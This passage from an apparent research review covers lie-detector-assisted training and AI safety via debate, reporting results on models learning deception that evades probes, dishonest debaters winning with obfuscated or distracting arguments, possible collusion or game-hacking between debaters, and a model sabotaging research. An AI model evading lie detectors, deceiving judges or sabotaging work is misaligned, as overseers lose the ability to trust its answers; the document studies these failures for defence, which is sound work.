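Even the weakest detector in the table produces labels that favour the truth in most pairs. A lie earns an average reward of 2 − 3t, where t is the detector's true-positive rate. At a rate of 60%, that is 0.2, compared with 1 for the truth. A model that could not tell which lies the detector would miss would therefore earn more by being honest.

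Training rewards individual answers, and a lie that the detector misses gets a higher reward than an honest answer, even if such lies are rare. If the reward model learns what distinguishes missed lies from flagged ones, it will score the missed ones above honest answers. Reinforcement learning can then find these lies, because the model being trained tries many answers and training makes the highest-scoring ones more likely. A detector with a higher true-positive rate makes this harder by leaving the reward model fewer missed lies to learn from.

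Cundy and Gleave checked this explanation with a reward model they had trained on the exact rewards. It recognised about 55% of the lies the probe missed when the probe's true-positive rate was 70%, and about 35% when the rate was 88%. Over the same range, the share of deceptive answers from the final model fell from about 90% to about 25%. They doubt that the reward model's difficulty recognising these lies can fully explain such a large drop.

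### When training led to honesty and when to evasion

In Cundy and Gleave's main experiments, on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the trained model's rate of deception changed abruptly when the detector's true-positive rate was roughly 70%. The model gave deceptive answers 8% of the time when trained with a detector that caught 95% of lies, and 93% of the time with one that caught 57%, although by the formula about 62% of the labels in the second case favoured the truth.

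The training method also affected how often the model deceived. Direct preference optimisation trains the model on the fixed pairs of answers, without having it generate its own. With a detector that caught 82% of lies, this method produced a model that deceived in 15% of its answers, and the rate stayed below 25% for all realistic detectors. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the method gives the model little chance to discover which of its own lies would score well. However, it usually trains models less effectively than reinforcement learning does.

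The third factor was how far training let the model drift from the reference model. Developers measure this drift by the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge. During reinforcement learning, the model maximises

reward − β × KL divergence

where a larger β holds it closer to the reference model. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, deception fell towards zero as Cundy and Gleave raised β. When they set β below 0.05, about 90% of the answers were undetected lies, and the wording became more and more formulaic. With a detector that caught about 90%, β made much less difference. The penalty works in favour of honesty only because the reference model is itself fairly honest.

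Many lies from the models that learned to evade the detector still scored well above typical honest answers, just below the threshold used in training. A lower threshold could have caught these lies, but with more false positives. A developer who looks only at the number of flags could therefore miss signs of deception in the scores.

Drift also matters when developers put a probe directly into the reward. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite 2026 work by Taufeeque and colleagues, who found that this can teach a model to hide its deception, but that a strong enough KL penalty or enough weight on the probe's penalty prevents it.

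Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derive a condition under which training without a lie detector rewards honesty more than bluffing. In one of their tasks, a model must say whether a program is correct. It earns b for answering "correct", which no test can confirm, and r for answering "buggy" and giving an input that makes the program fail. When the program is buggy, bluffing with "correct" always earns b, while an honest attempt earns r only if the input works, which happens with probability p. Honesty therefore earns more on average when pr is greater than b. One coding model's inputs worked 73.5% of the time before training, so r had to be more than about 1.36 times b.

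Across seven combinations of model and task, no run that met this condition ended with the model bluffing almost all the time. But when the reward for the honest answer was too high, with pr three times b, two coding models marked about half of the correct programs as buggy. In a logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe before training and did not train the model against it. The probe could still recover the right answer after the model had stopped giving it. This result fits Cundy and Gleave's advice to keep a separate monitor that is not used for labelling, so that developers can check whether a model has adapted to the detector they train with.

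### Larger models

Larger models could have made SOLiD work better, because probes tend to be more accurate on them, or worse, because larger reward models might learn the cheap reviewer's weaknesses more precisely. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion. They adjusted β during training so that every model drifted about equally far from its reference model.

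When the detector's true-positive rate was 99%, the share of answers that were deceptive and undetected fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The decline was statistically robust for true-positive rates of 80% and above, even with the largest model excluded. The 14% figure is less certain because it comes from one training run and 200 test prompts. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 10% to 20%.

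Some of the improvement has little to do with the detector. Before this training, the smallest models gave deceptive answers about 80% of the time and the largest less than 20%. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that small models often make up content, so some of these answers were probably honest errors. At true-positive rates up to 80%, larger reward models learned to favour undetected lies more strongly, but the greater honesty of the larger reference models offset this. The experiment is good evidence that SOLiD need not get worse as models grow, but weaker evidence that better detection is what makes large models honest.

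One answer in seven is also a high rate of undetected deception for a detector that caught 99% of the lies in the training data. Part of the gap arises because the test counted an answer as detected only if the probe scored it above 0.999, which is stricter than the threshold that gives a 99% true-positive rate.

The measured deception rate also depends on whether true but misleading answers count as deception. In one example, a museum curator asks whether the collection is ready for a gala, and the model replies that preparations are going smoothly without mentioning that a prized vase is probably counterfeit. GPT-4o, which judged the answers, called this truthful under Cundy and Gleave's instructions and deceptive under stricter ones. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with a 70% detector, the stricter instructions raised the measured deception rate from 57.5% to 74%. A human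 annotator agreed with the stricter verdict in 28 of the 33 cases where the two sets of instructions produced different verdicts.

### Unfamiliar data and false positives

In all of these results, the probe was trained on data similar to the data it had to label. Developers often won't have reliable labels for a new task, so Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained probes on other data and applied them to DolusChat. The final models were about as honest as before, but the probes flagged many more honest answers. At a true-positive rate of 90%, a probe trained on DolusChat flagged 0.3% of honest answers with Llama and 1.9% with Qwen. Probes trained on the MASK benchmark flagged 3.7% with Llama and between 43% and 67% with Qwen.

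False positives of this kind can greatly reduce the savings. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 answers are lies and the detector catches 900 of them. With a false-positive rate of 1.9%, the expensive reviewer must read 1,071 answers. With a rate of 43%, the reviewer must read 4,770, nearly half of the data. The savings also depend on lies being fairly rare. In the original experiment, half of the answers were lies, and Cundy and Gleave calculate that a detector with a true-positive rate of 80% would need about 54,600 expensive labels for 120,000 answers. They acknowledge that random checks might do as well in that case.

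A mismatch can also arise within one task. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the probe on answers written by other models and then applied it to the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's own answers. When set to catch most deceptive answers, the probe also flagged more than half of the truthful ones. Training it on the model's own answers largely solved this.

A version of the procedure called SOLiD-Defer stops using the expensive reviewer once the probe is trained and gives every flagged answer a reward of −1, even if it is truthful, so false positives distort the training. In preliminary tests, Cundy and Gleave saw deception rise again at true-positive rates above 90%, possibly because the extra false positives gave the reward model more information about the detector. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not find this effect, even when the probe flagged roughly half of the honest answers. They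 suggest, but did not test, that clearly honest answers still earned more reward than doubtful ones.

### Prompted and spontaneous deception

Hollinsworth and colleagues had Llama models answer the DolusChat questions to obtain lies in the models' own words. They usually added an instruction to deceive, but the models sometimes deceived without one. These spontaneous cases made up 271 of 2,979 deceptive test answers for the 8-billion-parameter model and 122 of 2,928 for the 70-billion-parameter model. The probe's AUROC for both kinds of deception combined was 0.94 on the smaller model and 0.98 on the larger.

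The researchers then compared each deceptive answer with a truthful answer to the same question and measured how often the probe gave the deceptive one the higher score. This paired AUROC was between 0.90 and 1.00 on prompted deception. On spontaneous deception, probes trained on the model's own answers scored 0.61 for the smaller model and 0.72 for the larger. Probes trained on DolusChat's pre-written answers scored 0.54 and 0.53, close to chance. At the threshold in use, the detector flagged only 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous cases and 2% of the larger model's.

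Hollinsworth and colleagues do not consider this strong evidence that the probe is broken, because the spontaneous cases are subtle and mislead mostly by omission or framing. Some of the labels are also debatable. In one case, a religious leader asks a logistics system how safe its donation shipments have been. The answer labelled deceptive discloses, in almost the same words as the truthful one, that explosives passed through undetected. Prompted lies may also be unusually easy to recognise. Some of the deceptive answers written for the experiment contain stage directions such as nervous laughter, and a probe could learn to detect the acting instead of the deception.

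Still, a cheap reviewer is most likely to miss subtle deception. If all the lies in a training set were like the spontaneous ones and the probe flagged 9% of them, only about 32% of the labels would favour the truth, according to the label formula. A lie would earn an average reward of 1.73, against 1 for an honest answer, so the model could gain by lying without learning which lies escape detection. A developer who had tested the probe only on prompted lies would expect most labels to favour the truth and honest answers to earn more.

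## How does a debate help a judge decide what they cannot check alone?

In SOLiD, a lie detector sends suspicious answers to a better-qualified reviewer. Debate instead leaves the decision with the reviewer who cannot recognise a lie without help, and rewards a second model for finding and explaining faults in the answer.

### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train models on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. In the simplest version, two models see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner based on an instruction, such as to choose the model that said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, and training makes winning statements more likely. Copies of a single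 model can play both sides. People do not have time to judge every debate, so a reward model can judge most of them instead.

After training, the user can take the model's opening answer without holding a debate. That answer should be honest because dishonest opening answers lost debates during training.

Most experiments since then have only staged debates between existing models, or between people, and measured whether the judge becomes more accurate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used mainly human debaters, and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) said that this work had shown how to make supervisors more accurate, but that the aim was to train more accurate models. Only a few groups have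 since trained debaters, including Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

### Why lying should be harder than refuting a lie

The proposal depends on the claim that "in the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting. They separately hypothesize that optimal play, in which neither debater could improve its chances by changing strategy, would produce honest information far beyond what the judge could work out alone.

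Irving and colleagues built a game that illustrates why lying in a debate can be hard. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is. The judge sees only their statements, and each player may reveal one pixel. The honest player says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. The liar has to explain the green, and says it is a blade of grass in front of a dog. The honest player replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Because each lie has to fit the rest of the picture, the honest player needs to find only one place where it does not. The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, but they had only played it informally.

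A more formal test used handwritten digits. Researchers trained an image classifier, as the judge, to recognise a digit from six of its pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. Two programs that could see the whole image then took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge's accuracy rose to 88.9%, even though the liar got the best of nine possible lies. Accuracy was only 74.4% when the liar did not have to name its digit in advance, so much of the benefit came from making it commit to one digit. However, the programs could not lie about a pixel, and a debate in words has no such guarantee.

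### One dispute, narrowed to a single sentence

Suppose a business owner asks whether a 300-page insurance policy pays for notifying customers after a thief steals a laptop that holds their data. The policy does pay, but the owner has no time to read it. Two models, Alice and Bob, have read all of it. In their debate, Alice answers yes and Bob answers no.

In the first exchange, Alice argues that section 4 covers the loss of customer data. Bob accepts this but says that section 19 excludes data on portable devices. In the second, Alice replies that the exclusion applies only to unencrypted devices. Bob accepts that the laptop was encrypted but denies that section 19 makes an exception for encryption. They now disagree only about the wording of section 19. In the third exchange, Alice quotes its last sentence, which says that the exclusion does not apply to encrypted devices. Bob cannot quote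 anything that contradicts it. The owner reads the sentence and decides for Alice.

The owner has checked one sentence out of 300 pages. For the rest, the owner relies on Bob, who has read everything and would have won by citing a better exclusion. Bob's failure to cite one is evidence that there is none. If an amendment on page 280 had deleted Alice's sentence, Bob could have quoted it and won. Alice would then have done better to answer no at the start. Training on debates is supposed to reward honest opening answers in this way.

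Irving and colleagues picture all possible arguments and replies as a tree, far too large for the judge to read. A debate follows one path through it. If both sides choose their strongest reply at every step, the end of that path is evidence about the whole tree. They compare debate to Go, where a novice can tell which of two strong players won by counting the score, without understanding the moves.

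Two rules keep a debate short. A debater who abandons one line of argument for another loses, and the debate ends when one side has no reply left that could change the judge's mind, however sure the judge already feels. But judges sometimes stop sooner. Michael and colleagues ran debates between people and found that a third of the judges' mistakes came when they ended the debate after a single round or immediately after changing their minds, before the other side could answer.

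The same approach works for long calculations. If the debaters disagree about how many prime numbers there are below a million, Alice can give a count for each half of the range and Bob can say which half is wrong. They then split that half in the same way, and after about 20 steps they disagree only about whether one number is prime, which the judge can test. A debater who claims that a proof thousands of pages long is wrong has to name the first faulty step, and cannot switch to another if that step turns out to be sound. Irving and colleagues think a judge could sometimes check such a step without understanding every term in it, although they expect readers to feel uneasy about this.

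### When the judge cannot check the last point

Suppose Bob denies that the laptop was encrypted. The debate narrows as before, and Alice can still quote the exception for encrypted devices. But the outcome depends on the state of a laptop that the thief has taken, and neither model has a record of it to show the owner. Irving and colleagues make the same point about a coin flip, which nobody can usefully debate if the coin stays hidden. The owner can only go by which model sounds more convincing, and may give up a valid claim because Bob argued well.

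A genuine quotation can also fail to settle the question. If section 19 required encryption "appropriate to the sensitivity of the data", the owner could confirm that the policy contains those words and still not know whether the laptop met the requirement. The debaters might then cite an industry standard, but this helps only if the owner can understand it.

In these cases the judge should decline to decide. Bowman wants judges to stay at 50% when one debater has performed better but has not given a fully satisfactory reason to believe its answer. Michael and colleagues encouraged this through their scoring. A judge who gave probability p to the correct answer scored log₂(p), minus 0.05 for each time they continued the debate. Before the penalty, a judge with no idea of the answer scores −1 by reporting 50%. If they instead report 90% for one side, they score −0.15 if that side is right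 and −3.32 if it is wrong, an average of −1.74 when they are guessing.

### Variants of the protocol

In the 2018 proposal, the debaters choose their own sides, so that training never requires a model to defend a lie. Michael et al. and Khan et al. instead assigned one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, so the judge always hears a case for both. Bowman also doubts that a model asked to pick a side would pick the one its evidence best supports.

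Assigning sides can make debate look better than it is, because the consultant it is compared with must then argue for the wrong answer half of the time. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, avoid this by letting both the debaters and the consultant argue for the answer they think is right. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, had earlier tried a compromise in which one debater chose its answer and the other had to oppose it.

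Speaking order can also give one side an advantage. In the digit experiment with six pixels and no advance commitment, the honest program won 81.5% of the time when it moved second and 67.4% when it moved first. Khan and colleagues had both debaters write their arguments at the same time in every round. Michael and colleagues did so only for the opening statements. In later rounds the debaters took turns, but the judge saw neither argument until both were finished, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write and the delay could have revealed who they were.

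Verified quotations prevent debaters from making up evidence. The judges in both experiments had to answer questions about a story they had not read. Khan and colleagues gave the debaters a tool that marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the story exactly, and they told the judge to trust only verified quotations. A debater can still quote a sentence out of context, and the opponent then has to supply the missing context. The judge does not need to see much of the story; in Michael and colleagues' human debates, the judge saw 3.5% of it on average.

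Some protocols let the judge ask questions, so that a debater cannot ignore a point the judge cares about. In preliminary tests with a model as judge, Elasky and colleagues found that judge questions made no significant difference to accuracy.

Cross-examination addresses evasion and ambiguity. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates between people on physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. In free-form debates, the dishonest debater often pretended not to understand a question or answered it with another question. The researchers therefore divided the debate into rounds. Each debater supported a claim with a few smaller claims, the opponent objected to some of them, and the next round dealt with only one of the disputed objections.

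Dishonest debaters could still exploit ambiguous wording. In one example, the dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The dispute narrows to the primes up to 10, and then to a claim that there are two between 5 and 10. If that range includes 5, the claim is true, but the debater has counted 5 twice. If it does not, the only prime is 7 and the claim is false. Cross-examination lets the honest debater question a copy of the opponent as it was when it made the claim. The copy has not seen which part of the argument is under attack, so it cannot choose the convenient meaning. The honest debater can then challenge the step that the copy's answer makes false, or show the judge that the opponent has contradicted itself.

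Many tasks don't come with two answers to choose between, so one model can propose an answer and another can criticise it. Elasky and colleagues allow the critic to agree with the proposer, in which case both can win or both can lose. In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiments, a model judge votes eight times on whether the answer is correct. If six votes are for the proposer, the proposer receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. This keeps the two models opposed, but it also rewards the critic for persuading the judge to reject a correct answer.

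When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals and kept only the critic's opening position, the judge did just as well. Their results therefore support giving the judge a critic, but do not show that narrowing a dispute over several exchanges helps. But their judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer, so the owner with the unread policy may have more to gain from further exchanges.

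### What the method assumes

The debaters must be about equally capable, because a much stronger liar could make claims that its opponent cannot refute. Using copies of one model largely ensures this, but copies are also likely to share blind spots, and debate cannot expose an honest error that both debaters make. Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to accept whatever both debaters agree on, so if both models overlooked the amendment on page 280, the owner would take the deleted sentence as valid.

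The debaters' interests must also stay opposed. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both models when both are honest, but this would require an independent test of honesty. Without one, the models could collude by telling consistent lies. A zero-sum reward removes the incentive to collude, as long as the models cannot tamper with the game. A sufficiently capable model might, for example, hack the software so that both sides always win.

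Judges have to be right about simple points, but Irving and colleagues worry that people may reject a sound argument because they already believe its conclusion is false. They suggest using several judges, selecting the better ones or training them. The judge must also be able to follow an argument for the right answer. Bowman says his version of debate fails on questions where even the simplest such argument is too complex for any human judge.

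If developers use debate for training, the models must also learn to debate well and keep doing so. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest and then forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any. A debater that starts lying again could then win.

Finally, the honest debater must be able to find the flaw in a false argument. Under Barnes and colleagues' rules, an argument stands if the opponent cannot show what is wrong with it. A dishonest debater could therefore win with a false argument so large that nobody can find the error.

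## Can an honest debater afford to expose every false argument?

Much of the early optimism about debate was based on a theorem from the 2018 proposal. In that theorem, the honest side always finds the error, however large the argument. Researchers have since tried to prove similar results for debaters with limited computing power.

### What a judge with little time can decide

For the theorem, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program that must finish in polynomial time, meaning that its running time may grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, such as the square. The problems that such a program can solve without help make up the class P. For problems in the class NP, it may be unable to find a solution but can check one that somebody else supplies, as a person might check a completed sudoku.

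Debate lets a judge decide questions they couldn't decide alone. If Alice makes one statement and Bob makes one reply, Alice can win whenever she has a statement that no reply defeats. In a longer debate, she needs a statement that leaves her with a good answer to every reply, and so on. Irving and colleagues showed that if the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge reaches the right answer to any problem in PSPACE when both debaters play optimally. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples include playing perfectly in a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns, and simulating a physical system over exponentially many steps.

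Optimal play can require more computation than real debaters can do. In the debate about counting primes, raising the limit from a million to 2^200, a 61-digit number, only lengthens the debate from about 20 steps to about 200. But Alice has to calculate the counts to give the right ones, and Bob has to calculate them to identify the false half. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^100 steps, which would occupy a computer performing a billion billion steps a second for about 40,000 years. The theorem sets this problem aside by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy and do not expect trained models to solve every problem in PSPACE.

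### One false sub-claim in a hundred

Suppose Alice tells the business owner that a new login system is safe, and supports this with 100 sub-claims, each about one part of the code. One of them is false. Both models know that the system is unsafe, because it resembles thousands of leaky systems in their training data, but neither can work out which part is faulty. If Bob challenges a sub-claim at random, he has a 1 in 100 chance of picking the false one. Otherwise the owner checks a true sub-claim and decides for Alice.

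In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. It is hard to solve because an honest argument can look the same to the judge as an obfuscated one. Suppose the system is safe and all 100 sub-claims are true, but a dishonest Bob insists that there is an error he can't locate. If the owner sides with Alice whenever Bob fails to find an error, obfuscated arguments will win, but if the owner sides with Bob, honest arguments of this length will lose. The owner could check sub-claims at random, but would have to check 95 of the 100 to have a 95% chance of finding a single false one. Barnes and Christiano point out that anyone able to do that many checks could skip the debate and have both sides write out their whole argument for a checker.

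Such arguments are easy to construct in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true. She claims that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false. It is the first if A is false and the second if A is true, because a true statement cannot imply a false one. Nobody who is unsure about A can tell which claim is false. Alice can split each claim in the same way, using new statements. After seven rounds of splitting she has 128 claims, and still only one is false.

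*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses an example about prime numbers to show that obfuscation can work even when the original question is easy. In the example, x is the product of two large random primes. A standard test quickly shows that x is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors, which RSA encryption relies on for its security. A dishonest Alice says that x is prime, divides the numbers from 1 to x into intervals, and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob has run the test, so he knows that she is wrong about at least one interval, but he would have to factor x to say which one. If he guesses, Alice divides the interval he chose into smaller ones and makes the same claim about each.

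Barnes and Christiano, who had used a similar example, doubt that it would fool a judge in practice. The honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than finding a mistake in the proof behind the test, so Bob's failure to name an interval means little. In their debates between people on physics puzzles, they saw no similar way to alert the judge, and they believe a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they studied. The honest arguments were also long and depended on many steps. Two that they had worked out less than halfway already contained about 30 claims each, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to decide correctly. The project was small, and according to a reply under the post, nobody had systematically shown the arguments to other experts to see if they could find the flaws. The project is good evidence that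 people can build obfuscated arguments in ordinary language, but it does not show how often models would win with them.

This problem greatly reduces what debate can achieve in theory. With cross-examination and debaters of unlimited computing power, Barnes and Christiano had extended the 2018 result from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose full proofs are exponentially long. If the honest debater's computing power is limited, they now expect debate to support only conclusions in the class MA. Roughly, these are conclusions with a proof short enough for the debaters to write out and for the judge to check using some random choices. In their view, a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would probably find a flaw. The argument must therefore be either short or robust, meaning that its conclusion would fail only if many of its steps were wrong.

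### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposed a protocol for arguments short enough to write out in full. A companion essay, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, gives the example of reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. One debater, Alice, follows the researcher's instructions and records every step, including her prediction of what a human expert would say about the quality of each study. The other debater, Bob, points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. With 2,000 studies and five quality criteria, Alice would predict 10,000 human judgements and the judge would make one.

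The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the judge and the honest debater. If the task takes T steps, the honest debater needs at most about T × log T steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant as T grows. The result also covers questions on which human judgements vary. For these questions, Alice predicts how likely each verdict is, and if Bob challenges a prediction, the judge collects several verdicts to test it.

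These guarantees assume that a person can judge every step and that Alice has time to write them all down. The second assumption may often fail. A model might have learned a shortcut that answers a question in a million steps, when spelling out the reasoning for a person would take a trillion. Alice could write down only the million steps and expand whichever one Bob challenges. But some of those steps may then be questions that neither model can answer, and Alice can hide one false answer among them, which brings back the obfuscated argument.

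The essay suggests letting Bob test whether Alice can answer such questions. In the prime number example, he could multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain interval. If the copy denies a factor that Bob knows is there, he has caught her making a claim she cannot support. The test does not work for some problems, such as certain puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, where producing a puzzle along with its solution is as hard as solving one. According to a reply under the essay, the researchers did not know how to make the idea work in general.

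### Giving probabilities instead of finding the error

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues first published in 2025, no longer requires Bob to find the false sub-claim. He only has to say how likely each sub-claim is to be true. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator, and the debate proceeds as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
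2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and breaks her claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The protocol uses Bob's probabilities to pick at random which sub-claims count as true, and works out whether Alice's claim would follow. On average, Alice gains if she was right about the direction of Bob's error and loses if she was wrong, and the amount depends on the size of the error.
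5. Alice picks a sub-claim for the next round, and they repeat the process from step 2. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities.

In the login example, obfuscation earns Alice almost nothing, because Bob can say that exactly one of the 100 sub-claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He then gives each sub-claim a 99% chance of being true, but the system as a whole no chance of being safe. To earn much, Alice has to pick a sub-claim whose probability is clearly wrong. She does not know where the error is either, so she will probably pick a true one, for which 99% is only one percentage point too low. If she splits that sub-claim into another 100 and hides an error again, Bob will be off by at most 0.01 percentage points.

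However, an honest Alice could lose to the same tactic. If all 100 sub-claims were true, a dishonest Bob could still say that exactly one was false. He would be wrong by one percentage point about each part and by 100 points about the whole system. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee that an honest Alice can win therefore applies only if her argument is stable. An argument is stable if errors of at most ε in the probability of each sub-claim lead to an error of at most ρ × ε in the probability of the conclusion, where ρ is fairly small.

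In the login argument, ρ is 100. It is much lower for the claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies, or one sixth of all the studies, would have to be wrong to overturn that majority. To be sure of overturning the conclusion, Bob would have to lower the probability that each favourable study is right by 25 percentage points, so ρ is 4.

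Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if an honest Alice has a stable argument and can answer its sub-claims, she earns at least a certain reward against any Bob. They also prove that for any dishonest Alice, some Bob can keep her average reward low without using much more computing power than she does. This second result does not require stability. If Alice has only unstable arguments for a true answer, the protocol rejects the answer because it could not distinguish her argument from a false one. The July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem and defines stability by the overall probability of each sub-claim, where the earlier version used its probability given the others.

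Using the guarantee may take a lot of computing power. The bound on Bob's computing power includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims per round. That factor is 512 for three sub-claims and about a billion for ten. To keep q small, Alice would have to arrange 100 sub-claims in several layers, but each extra layer shrinks the reward that the theorem guarantees her. That reward is 1/ρ^(d+1) for d layers, or 1/4,096 with five layers and a ρ of 4. These are worst-case bounds, so training might do better. But the theorem shows only that a suitable Bob exists for each strategy Alice might adopt, and training would still have to find him.

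### How much the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, February 2026) measures the judge's work by the number of bits, or single yes-or-no values, that the judge reads. Suppose an answer depends on a calculation with a million simple logical operations. Alice writes down the result of each one, and Bob gives the number of an operation that he says is wrong. His message takes 20 bits, because 2^20 is just over a million. The judge reads those 20 bits, Alice's result for that operation and the two values that went into it, for a total of 23 bits.

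The same method can shorten the judge's work in other debates. Alice writes out, step by step, how the judge would evaluate the debate, and Bob points to a mistake in her account. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that for any problem that debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge needs to read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. They also prove that if every bit of a million-bit question can affect the answer, the judge must read at least about 20 bits, and that choosing at random which bits to read lowers that minimum by at most three.

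The researchers say that a judge needs to read only around 20 bits to decide a million-bit question, however complex the problem is, but that figure is close to the minimum. If evaluating the debate takes as many operations as the square of the question's length, their method requires reading 43 bits. That is still very little, although a person may need an hour to judge one claim about a software library. The result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, which is a more serious limitation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the judge's work stays this small when that power is limited, and whether debates between real language models follow the same pattern.

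### Rejecting fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a later protocol that gives Bob a simpler task than estimating probabilities. Alice lists her sub-claims and says which are true. Bob can then either win by showing that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them, or pick a sub-claim for the next round. After the last round, a human judges the sub-claim they have reached.

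In the researchers' example, Alice's conclusion holds if a majority of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Suppose she says 66 do. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 really support it, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob checks one of those 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of finding an error. If she says only 50 support it, Bob may have to check all 50. The table extends the calculation to other numbers.

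| Papers that Alice says support her | Papers she must be wrong about if the conclusion is false | Chance that a random pick finds one |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | at least 1 | 2% |
| 55 | at least 6 | 11% |
| 66 | at least 17 | 26% |
| 80 | at least 31 | 39% |
| 99 | at least 50 | 51% |

Li and colleagues show that the stability number ρ from prover-estimator debate is equivalent to fractional block sensitivity, a quantity computer scientists already used to study how many checks an untrusted proof needs. Calculating ρ also shows how often Bob should pick each sub-claim so that, if Alice is lying, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one. Over three rounds with a ρ of 4, his chance of reaching a false final sub-claim is at least one in 64, and about 190 attempts give him a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If each claim splits into 99 sub-claims, three rounds produce 970,299 final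 sub-claims, so this method saves Bob a lot of searching.

The guarantee is also stronger because it holds for every question, whereas the prover-estimator guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds only on average across questions. Honesty is now each debater's best strategy regardless of what the other does, while in prover-estimator debate Bob might need a different strategy for each dishonest Alice. Li and colleagues expect this change to make training more stable.

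But the new protocol works for the same stable arguments as the old one. If a conclusion needs all 100 of its supporting steps, ρ is 100 and the protocol saves nothing over checking every step. Alice can use the 2023 protocol if she can write out the whole argument. Otherwise, she has to find another argument that tolerates some errors. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only use human judgements, without assumptions about how people reach them. The proofs do not show how many important questions have a stable argument.

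### When the judge runs out of patience

An honest debater who knows exactly what is wrong with an argument can still lose if the debate is too short. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, modelled this with a world of separate facts, all known to the debaters. Each statement reveals one fact. The debaters do not lie about the facts, because the judge could check a disputed one and penalise the liar. The judge draws the correct conclusion from the revealed facts, but can take in only a limited number of statements. Each debater does better the closer its answer is to the judge's final belief.

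If each side can make N statements and the answer depends on no more than N facts, the honest debater wins, because they can reveal every relevant fact. In a shorter debate, the best strategy may be to give a wrong answer.

This can happen when the outcome stays undecided until the end, which makes the debate unstable. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of ten switches are on, and each switch is equally likely to be on or off. The judge learns nothing useful until all ten settings are known, so if the debate ends after eight statements, the judge still gives each answer a 50% chance. The best answer for both debaters is then "50%", although both know the truth.

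A dishonest debater can also use distracting evidence, meaning true statements that suggest the wrong answer until the judge hears several other facts. Suppose each side can make ten statements, and putting one distracting fact in context takes three. If the dishonest debater presents five such facts, the honest one would need 15 statements to reply, five more than the limit. Kovařík and Carey note that even in this simple model, debaters can have an incentive to confuse the judge or stall to avoid losing. More rounds would help but would take more of the judge's time.

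### When would winning debates imply honesty?

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute set out what else would have to be true for debate training to produce an honest model. They outline a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. They imagine an AI company that uses a model for its own research and worries that the model might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. The model works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, and the company resets the data centre after each report. Debate training continues while the model is in use.

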